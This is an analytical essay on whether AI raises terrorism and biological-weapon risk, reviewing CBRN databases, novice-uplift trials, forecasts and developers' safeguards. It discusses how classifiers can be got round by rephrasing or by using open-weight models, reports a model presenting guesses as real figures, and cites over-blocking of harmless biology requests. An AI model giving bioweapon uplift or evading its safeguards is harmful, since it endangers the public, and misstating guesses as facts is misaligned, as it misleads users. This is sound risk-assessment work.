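Without such a study, people rely on what they know about terrorists, and reach different conclusions. Many specialists expect AI mainly to make terrorists' existing work easier. Terrorists have generally preferred cheap, reliable tools. Governments warned in the 2000s of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but attackers in the 2010s used knives and cars. Chatbots make it quicker to study a target, but terrorists could already do that with online maps, photographs and small drones.

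CSIS adds that most problems in an attack have little to do with a lack of information. Untrained people panic, make careless mistakes and mishandle logistics, and complicated operations require money, trust and experience. A failed attack also sets a group back, so groups have reason to keep using methods that work. CSIS therefore expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" but no wave of highly sophisticated attacks. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism similarly said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (ADF, 2026).

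I would not dismiss

 cheaper work as harmless, though, because its effect depends on what a group is short of. If one experienced planner needs a month to prepare each raid and AI halves that time, the group could carry out twice as many raids. If it is short of ammunition, the planner just has more free time.

Ryan Brobst, of the think tank FDD, argues the opposite in Breaking Defense. Brobst thinks AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and ordinary bombs, which already kill thousands of people a year. Brobst compares similar attacks with very different death tolls. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attack killed 14, and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. Brobst attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

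One attack like Oklahoma City kills as many people as about 34 like Boston, so even a slight increase in the share of very large attacks would raise $h$ considerably. That supports the concern, but the pairs are weaker evidence about the effect of information. The Oklahoma City bombers had been soldiers, and they learned from their military training, printed manuals and a novel, in 1995, when few people had the internet. The Boston bombers had not been soldiers, but they had instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. The Paris attackers were a larger team backed by an organisation, which a chatbot can't provide.

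Brobst's other example is stronger. Militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and they use AI to translate the manual and an instructional video into their own language. AI replaces someone hard to find who knows the weapon or at least reads Russian. The scenario is hypothetical, but former Boko Haram members have described asking chatbots about captured weapons in much the same way.

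The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because CSIS also says that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. If a group kills 1,000 people a year and AI raises that by 5%, another 50 people die each year. That is a large increase compared with the 70 or so deaths linked to all the cases in the tracker combined. But it probably wouldn't show up in the tracker, because no single attack would look different.

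### Nine predictions about a first major attack

Forecasts are another way to test such views. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

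The predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical terrorism, so another conventional attack like those in Delhi and Las Vegas would not test them. Predictions about how an attack happens also can't be tested until one occurs. After an attack, investigators would have to establish which model the attackers used, how they got it, which safeguards failed and what the answers contributed, and publish enough for others to check. People would also need to agree beforehand on what "AI-enabled" means. If any use of a chatbot is enough, the first major attack will almost certainly qualify, because most people planning anything complicated will soon be using one, but a definition that requires the attack to have been impossible without AI might never be met.

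Similar forecasts for conventional attacks would be easier to score because there are so many attacks. The view that AI mostly saves effort would be hard to defend if novices began to complete large bombings much more often in places that had chatbots but no new trainers or weapons. If ISWAP's attacks had improved no faster after several years of organised AI use than those of comparable groups without it, that would cast serious doubt on the view that AI poses a greater threat.

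## Which groups try to obtain biological weapons

Terrorist groups seldom try to obtain biological weapons. Researchers at the University of Maryland keep the main public record, a database of cases since 1990 in which violent non-state actors used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sought them or planned to. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 such cases up to June 2024. About 77% involved a chemical agent and 22% a biological one, and some involved both.

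Righetti quotes slightly older figures of 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, 263 of which succeeded. Biological weapons accounted for 130 of the attempts and 26 of the successes. Binder's totals are a little higher.

| | Righetti | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| All CBRN events | 581 | 593 |
| "Successful" (Righetti), or attacks and attempted attacks (Binder) | 263 | 284 |
| Biological events | 130 | about 132 |
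| Biological events that were "successful", or attacks and attempted attacks | 26 | 28 |

The numbers in the two columns are so close that Righetti's "successful" cases are probably those that reached an attack or an attempted attack, which is not the same as obtaining a weapon. Some or all of the 12 extra events may be older plots, because the Maryland team also adds cases it had missed.

The database distinguishes pursuit, possession and attack. According to an article in War on the Rocks, pursuit covers everything from discussing whether to seek an agent to trying and failing to get one. Possession means that someone got an agent but didn't use it. Possession doesn't always lead to an attack, because a terrorist who has a pathogen may be unable to deliver it well enough to do great harm (NDU Press, 2018). By Binder's figures, about 21% of biological plots reached an attack or attempted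 attack, compared with about 52% of chemical plots. Across all CBRN weapons, only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have caused deaths from the agent itself, with a total of 546 deaths in about 35 years.

About half of the biological events involved toxins. That leaves roughly 65 events involving pathogens, or two a year worldwide, and some of those involved only talk.

Every biological attack or attempted attack that Binder records since 2011 used a toxin, but this record is compatible with a true rate of pathogen attacks as high as about one every four years. If such attacks occur at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in the twelve and a half years from January 2012 to June 2024 is $e^{-12.5\lambda}$, which is still 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.24.

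### Attempts that leave no record

The database relies entirely on public sources, so it misses plots that nobody reported. Attacks are hard to hide, but a group that reads about a pathogen for a month and gives up leaves nothing for journalists to report. Binder knows of only 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned. All 22 recorded events by anti-abortion extremists were attacks, probably because their abandoned plans went unnoticed.

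The number of recorded events also depends on how open a country's officials are. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two other events in the whole period. The United States accounts for 21% of all events. It has a similar lead in a companion database of individual perpetrators, and Binder suspects that its open courts and press explain much of that lead.

If the database is missing as many failed biological plots as it contains, the true number of attempts is about 236 instead of 132, and the share that reached an attack is 12% instead of 21%. This matters for AI even though the number of known attacks would be the same. Better technical advice could make a large difference if many people try and fail, but it would help few people if hardly anyone tries.

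### The organisations that try

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, used open-source data on terrorist organisations around the world to look for features that distinguish those that pursue CBRN weapons. Organisations were more likely to pursue them if they had allies or were based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key*, a summary by the Maryland centre that runs the database, adds that large organisations were more likely to pursue such weapons and inexperienced ones less likely to use them. The researchers found no significant link with religious ideology.

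*Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism* (McCann, 2021) used a different dataset and did find a link with ideology. Its strongest predictors included being an individual rather than a group and having an Islamist ideology. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A "religious" category combines jihadists with cults and other believers who may have no interest in these weapons, so an effect specific to jihadists could disappear in the average. Jihadist groups also tend to have many allies, so an effect that appears to come from ideology in one model may appear to come from alliances in a model that includes them.

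Later work on insurgents gave similar results about alliances. START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* found that the insurgent organisations most likely to pursue CBRN weapons were lethal, well connected and based in wealthy countries. But these features didn't necessarily make an organisation better at acquiring a weapon. *Breaking taboos*, a study of 140 insurgent organisations between 1998 and 2012, found that groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons, perhaps because a group willing to destroy a shrine cares less about other norms as well.

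So few groups pursue such weapons that none of these features helps much in predicting which group will try next. Suppose that four groups in 100 pursue them, that half of all groups have allies, and that allied groups are three times as likely to try. Only three of the 50 allied groups would then be pursuing a weapon. The evidence is also mostly about chemical weapons. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) modelled both the pursuit and the use of chemical weapons, but only the pursuit of biological ones, presumably because there were too few biological attacks to analyse.

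The finding about alliances still matters for a count of groups with AI. Islamic State's trainers reportedly took AI to ISWAP through such an alliance. If alliances spread AI skills and are also associated with interest in CBRN weapons, the groups that gain access to AI will be more likely to pursue those weapons than groups picked at random. But the two Boko Haram factions are insurgents, and insurgents have shown very little interest in biological weapons. Binder links at least 43% of all recorded CBRN attacks to active insurgencies, but describes insurgents' biological efforts as mostly exploratory and at a very low level.

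Education seems to be a weak guide to who will seek biological weapons. A study that Maryland Today describes as exploratory compared American extremists with people who had pursued chemical or biological weapons and found no evidence that education affected the choice to pursue them. Many terrorists are well educated. In CTC Sentinel, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recalls a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. The most common subject was engineering, which is of limited help in growing a pathogen.

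### Why most groups don't try

Guns and bombs usually serve a group's purposes better than biological weapons. Bergen compares Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people with guns at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, with Bruce Ivins, the army scientist who the FBI believes sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers, yet the letters killed only about a tenth as many people. Similarly, when al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, people died in the explosions but not from the gas, according to the CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers.

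Plotters themselves abandoned 32 of the plots, and in at least 12 of those cases they turned to a conventional plot instead. In 2016, for example, a British couple gave up on ricin and turned to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot to try to bomb an aircraft, then went back to chemicals when the bombing failed, before the authorities stopped it. The cell seems to have cared more about carrying out an attack than about which weapon it used.

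A group that pursues biological weapons risks infecting its own people and losing local support. Its programme can also take years and lead to its discovery without producing anything. These risks vary by weapon. Poisoning one official with ricin endangers no supporters and may even impress them, so the reasons against starting an epidemic are weak evidence of whether a group would use a toxin.

Besides causing many deaths, groups that seek biological weapons may want to make an area unusable, deliver a weapon covertly or gain status over rivals, according to NDU Press. Bergen describes several jihadists who sought ricin but did not use it, including a doctor linked to ISKP whom Indian police arrested in Gujarat in 2025 with material suitable for making it.

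### Ideologies that weaken the restraints

Some ideologies make mass killing acceptable or even desirable. An apocalyptic cult, for instance, may see a catastrophe as part of its plan. Cults account for 44 of the 593 events in Binder's database and 27 of the attacks. One cult, Aum Shinrikyo, caused the surge of attacks in the early 1990s by itself.

Al-Qaeda's leaders treated acquiring such weapons as a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) argues that senior leaders still intend to do so. In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a fatwa permitting the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. Islamists of all kinds account for 199 events, the most of any ideology, but only 70 attacks.

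The manifesto of the Norwegian far-right terrorist Anders Breivik advocated biological weapons, especially anthrax. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no evidence has emerged of him obtaining any. Right-wing extremists appear in 22 events and two attacks.

Ideology can remove a reason for a group not to seek biological weapons without giving it the means to obtain them. *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, lists three conditions for use: leaders who want the weapon, people who can get the materials, and members with the technical ability. A chatbot could most easily help with technical ability.

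### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure means

Aum Shinrikyo wanted biological weapons and could afford to pursue them. According to Bleek in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, the cult ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered and continued despite repeated failures. It worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin but never produced an effective biological weapon. It had more success with chemical weapons, making the sarin it used in the Tokyo subway attack.

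Bergen takes the case as proof of how hard such weapons were to make. Islamic State's record later supported the same conclusion. The group had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Bergen nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to let terrorists make pathogens they could not have made before.

Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich also dispute the view, which they had often heard from security officials, that Aum's failure shows the danger is exaggerated. Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026) summarises their November 2026 War on the Rocks article in detail in Russian. They argue that Aum had biologists, but not ones with the right expertise. Seiichi Endo, who ran the programme, had studied veterinary medicine and left a graduate course in virology unfinished, but the cult worked mostly with bacteria and their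 toxins. He also gave important tasks to members with no training in biology.

The way the cult was organised made things worse. Secrecy kept members from consulting people who knew more, and the hierarchy left technical decisions to leaders who didn't understand them. Because members competed with one another, projects went ahead without proper testing. When the cult considered buying equipment to spread its agent, its leader, Shoko Asahara, refused to wait two months for it and ordered members to build their own, which kept breaking down.

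I find Marshall and Juelich's explanation of why Aum failed convincing. It makes the failure less reassuring, but it doesn't mean the cult would probably have succeeded without its known mistakes, because it might then have run into another difficulty. Aum is also a single case, and an organisation that is secretive, obedient to one leader and willing to kill thousands may be prone to these mistakes.

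### Which of these failures AI could fix

The missing expertise is the most obvious gap that an AI model might fill. The European Leadership Network attributes the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax work mainly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Endo's strain was harmless to people and suitable only for a vaccine. A good adviser might have spotted such a mistake early, and Marshall and Juelich point out that leading models now outperform experts at finding errors in virology procedures. Researchers have run separate trials to test whether such advice helps novices in the laboratory.

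AI could also make it easier for a group to keep its plans secret. CSIS notes that AI lets small groups do work that used to require more people and expertise, and a group that needs fewer specialists has fewer people who might inform on it. This advantage is smaller if the group uses a company-run chatbot.

Bad leadership is harder for AI to fix. A leader who overrules his scientists can also overrule a chatbot, and rivals inside a group could each find a chatbot answer that supports their own project. Boko Haram's commanders did take advice from AI, according to former members, but they could see within days whether a raid had gone better. Leaders of a biological programme get feedback much more slowly, so they could follow bad advice for months before noticing.

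Some obstacles have little to do with information. Al-Qaeda recruited a microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, hoping to get a weapon quickly and cheaply. Ahmed complained about shortages of money, staff and time, had trouble getting dangerous strains, and was unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself. An AI model could have answered his questions, but someone would still have had to get the materials and do the work.

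### Could access to AI lead to more attempts?

People who now dismiss a biological attack as impossible might try one if a chatbot made it look feasible. Righetti assumes this in a model of lone attackers. In the model, capable AI doubles the yearly chance that a science graduate who can make a virus tries to do so, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. The chance also doubles for people with neither a science degree nor a biology doctorate, from 0.01 to 0.02 in a million, but stays at 0.3 in a million for biologists with doctorates.

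These attempt rates are assumptions. Holding them constant and multiplying the model's central values lowers the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic with AI by roughly two-fifths.

The internet is a rough precedent for AI models. It made scientific information far easier to find, and in 2018 an Islamic State supporter in Cologne with no previous expertise produced ricin with the help of online tutorials. Yet CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Better policing and Islamic State's loss of territory could have hidden an effect of the internet, and a web page, unlike an AI model, can't answer follow-up questions. Still, the decline is evidence that easier access to information doesn't reliably produce more attempts.

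There is little direct evidence on whether terrorist groups use AI to seek biological weapons. In five cases that Anthropic made public, people who concealed which country they were in wanted Claude's help to enhance a pathogen or a toxin, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber 2026). The requests show that some people seek such help, but not that they were terrorists, that they intended an attack or that they would have done nothing without a chatbot. According to Bergen, the AI use that former Boko Haram members described did not include work on weapons of mass destruction.

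The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* can't yet show whether AI models have changed how often groups try to obtain biological weapons. It was at version 1.20, from December 2024, so it misses the period in which models improved most. Even an up-to-date version would be slow to show a change. If serious attempts to make a contagious pathogen occur once a decade, a doubling would mean two in ten years instead of one, and nobody could distinguish that from chance.

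Researchers may learn more from abandoned plots. AI could increase the number of serious attempts without drawing anyone new to biological weapons, by keeping plotters going past the point where they used to give up. Court records and interviews with people who considered such a weapon might show why they stopped, and whether a chatbot encouraged them to continue or persuaded them that it was too hard.

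## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

To carry out a biological attack, a group has to plan it, acquire materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent without getting caught. Planning depends mostly on information, so AI models can help a great deal with it. To acquire materials, a group has to know what to get, but it also needs money and a convincing reason for wanting them. Laboratory work takes equipment, time and practice, although a good adviser can reduce some of the practice needed by spotting mistakes. Release is partly an engineering problem, and Aum Shinrikyo had trouble with both the engineering and the biology. A chatbot can also advise a group on secrecy, but a member may still go to the police.

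AI could therefore improve a group's plan a lot but its chance of success only a little. Researchers have run trials to measure how much AI helps. In most of them, people answered questions or wrote plans, and only a few took place in a laboratory.

### Trials without a laboratory

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known early trial in 2024. Its 45 participants, who had varying experience of biology and AI, worked in teams to plan a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use only the internet and others to use the internet plus a language model. The teams with a model didn't write significantly better plans, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by Peppin and colleagues. Those models are now about three years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

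Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models from around the first half of 2025 greatly improved novices' accuracy on hard biology problems. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four.

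These numbers are impressive, but five of the eight question sets were multiple choice, and choosing the right answer to a question about an experiment is much easier than doing the experiment. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results on the written questions come from only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them. So the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. This gap may shrink as people get used to handing whole tasks to AI agents. Safeguards didn't hold the participants back much, and about 90% reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for both research and weapons.

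### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. The virus they used was harmless. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the people grading their samples didn't know who had used AI.

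The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The secondary results look somewhat better for AI. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, though none of the main comparisons was statistically significant. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, this gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

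Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI did better on 21 of them. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result. Still, AI probably helped the novices a little.

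Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. Over the weeks, AI users came to think less of the models' help, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy AI users were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

### Why the result doesn't settle the question

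The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that would have been easy to detect. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025.

The trial's result is also out of date. Participants had particular trouble with a task that required a correct design and matching materials, because the models often got both wrong. Better models are most likely to fix this kind of problem, since it came from wrong information rather than poor lab technique. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer such errors, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial,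 warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create risks that neither technology presents to the same degree alone.

Trained people are likely to get more out of a model than novices, because they can judge its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in tests with outside specialists and in-house scientists, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. In an earlier Anthropic trial, also from 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates worked on plans with or without AI. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it averaged 0.37, although none of the plans seemed fully workable.

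Nobody seems to have published a trial in which trained biologists did the laboratory work. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because a group that seriously wants a biological weapon will try to recruit someone with training, as al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo did. It is plausible, though untested, that a group with one mediocre biologist has the most to gain from AI, because he would know enough to question the model's answers and the model could cover the fields he never studied.

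A real attempt would be harder than the trial in other ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. Participants did each task separately instead of joining them into one process, and they did not have to work in secret. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined group might have years.

### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. If making a weapon depends on that skill, an AI model that gives advice only in text can't help much, however capable it is.

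In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI models had already increased the risk, and that developers' safety tests underestimated it because developers wrongly assumed that the crucial skills can't be put into words. They pointed to people who taught themselves dangerous technical work without formal training, including Anders Breivik, who made his own explosives. They also examined several models from 2024 and concluded that these could already give accurate guidance in words on much of what a weapon-maker needs to get right.

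By contrast, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, argues that the evidence for a serious increase in risk is immature. The studies available in 2024 were small, and one of the first had three groups of three or four students. These studies measured what people could find out or plan, but knowledge is only part of what an attack requires.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, had already answered a similar objection. It argued that materials and equipment may be the real obstacle today, but that laboratory automation and outsourcing could make them easier to get. Some knowledge also helps people get around barriers to acquiring materials. And someone who knows about more dangerous weapons may do more harm if he succeeds, even if success remains unlikely. The point about automation is a forecast, so it is a better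 reason to keep measuring the risk than to believe the risk is already high.

The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can pick up hands-on skills without a teacher. But these novices learned it from videos and web pages, so the skill was less of a barrier than expected and there was less room for AI to help. About 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided, which fits Peppin and colleagues' point that access to information isn't enough.

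Breivik's case shows that a patient amateur can follow difficult instructions, but it is less relevant to biological weapons because explosives don't have to be kept alive. Even when a model describes a procedure correctly, a reader may not be able to carry it out, and Hong's participants often couldn't.

### What forecasters expect

Trials can measure how much AI helps with particular tasks, but working out what that means for the risk of an epidemic still takes judgment. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then revised their answers for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a new capability, and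 for scenarios with added safeguards.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the same institute, asked 77 people a similar question before and after they learned the result of the Hong trial. Its question also covered outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage.

| Assumption | Median probability in 2028 |
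|---|---|
| **Experts in the 2025 survey** | |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |
| **All respondents in the later survey** | |
| Before the result of the Hong trial | 0.3% |
| After the result | 0.2% |
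| A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The 1.5% forecast assumed that AI would match the best virologists on the test, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done by April 2025. Most experts had expected this only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If the experts meant their answers literally, they should have raised their forecast fivefold once o3 matched the virologists.

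The later survey suggests that other experts did not. It began after August 2025, months after o3's result, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people and the question was slightly broader, so the comparison is rough. One possible explanation is that the experts in the first survey expected an AI that could pass this test to be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

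Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the later survey, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have persuaded them, but people also tend to move towards the group when they see what others think.

Virologists were the least accurate at predicting the trial's results. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner, although the sample included only 17 of them. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and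 nine raised it. Most still expected slow progress. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Respondents treated laboratory skill as only part of the problem. When they imagined that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, their median estimate of the risk only roughly doubled. None of these estimates is for terrorism alone, because Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused.

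### Where developers put their own models

AI companies have to decide before each release whether a model is capable enough to need special protection. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

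Throughout autumn 2026, Anthropic treated its leading models as above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2. It calls the CB-1 judgement conservative because it can't say with confidence that the models are above that threshold. On a virology troubleshooting test, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1.

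The judgement on CB-2 depends more on human opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No specialist has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The specialists found the model strong at planning and reviewing the literature, but it rarely had new ideas, its plans were optimistic, and it sometimes presented guesses as if they were real figures.

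In a separate exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, five teams all used AI. Those led by general microbiologists did nearly as well as those with specialists in plant disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart by their work. With so few teams and none working without AI, the exercise can't show how much of this result was due to the model, though seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without it.

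Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was somewhat better again. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce its users' work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results and agrees that the model is below CB-2. He criticizes Anthropic for not saying what result would put a model above that threshold, and he doubts that this method will predict a sudden jump in ability.

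*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar criticism from outside Anthropic and recommends larger human tests and independent assessments. This seems right because, although Anthropic has published far more than it had to, it chooses the tests, interprets the results and sells the model.

OpenAI has two comparable levels, "High" and "Critical". High broadly means that a model can help novices make known biological or chemical threats. Critical means that it can help experts make new ones or do the whole job without people. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate tests for the two levels. Google DeepMind sets formal thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, as *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes. Each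 company defines its levels and picks its tests differently, so two models with the same label may not be equally dangerous.

The lower threshold matters most for terrorist groups, because very few have the well-resourced team that CB-2 assumes, but many could find someone with a science degree. Resources still make a difference below CB-2. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

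### What stands between a model and a group

If the most capable models could already help a group make a biological weapon, the risk depends heavily on whether the group can get that help. Anthropic protects its models with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. It also pays outsiders to find ways round these defences, prepares to respond quickly to new jailbreaks and guards the model weights against theft. With these measures in place, it considers the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible.

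Classifiers also block legitimate science. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of those it had blocked were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still refused riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change needn't have made the model more dangerous, since blocking harmless questions doesn't protect anyone. But every developer has to decide how much to block, and its customers give it a reason to block less.

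Refusal rates are a poor measure of how well such filters work, because users can rephrase a request and ask again. Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, but that figure also depends on which requests Meta chose to test.

Researchers with a good reason can get a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The application process should keep out an ordinary terrorist group, which would struggle to pass as a research institute. It would do less to stop an insider such as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, because his job as an army scientist would have been a strong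 reason to approve him.

Another safeguard is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check their customers and what they are buying. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that compulsory screening and better protection against jailbreaks would together remove most of the added risk. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone evade this screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but the company doubts that success on this test would mean a working virus. It plans to stop using the test.

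Open-weight models weaken the protections that depend on the developer. In late 2026, the best of them were about three months behind closed models in general ability, which would put them level with the closed models of that summer. By that summer, Anthropic was treating its leading models as above CB-1. If the lag is equally short in biology, which nobody has shown, a group able to run one of these open-weight models could get similar help without a classifier monitoring its use. The remaining obstacles would be suppliers who check their customers, failed experiments, and the police.

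## From access to a probability of attack

An estimate of the probability of a biological attack has to combine how many people might try, how willing they are, and how likely they are to succeed. The most detailed public attempt at such an estimate seems to be a 2025 model by Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI.

The model covers only epidemics that a lone actor starts on purpose. A lone actor can be one person or a team of up to five, as long as no terrorist organisation or state directs them. This excludes organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to improve their chances.

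### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti starts with the number of people who have the education and money to try. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a biology doctorate that teaches the relevant laboratory skills. Past classes were smaller and some older graduates' skills are out of date, so the working-age population contains the equivalent of about 16 such classes. About 60% of these people could afford the equipment, and the world has about 3.5 times as many of them as the United States. Multiplying these figures gives a little under 90,000 people, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Similar calculations give 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people.

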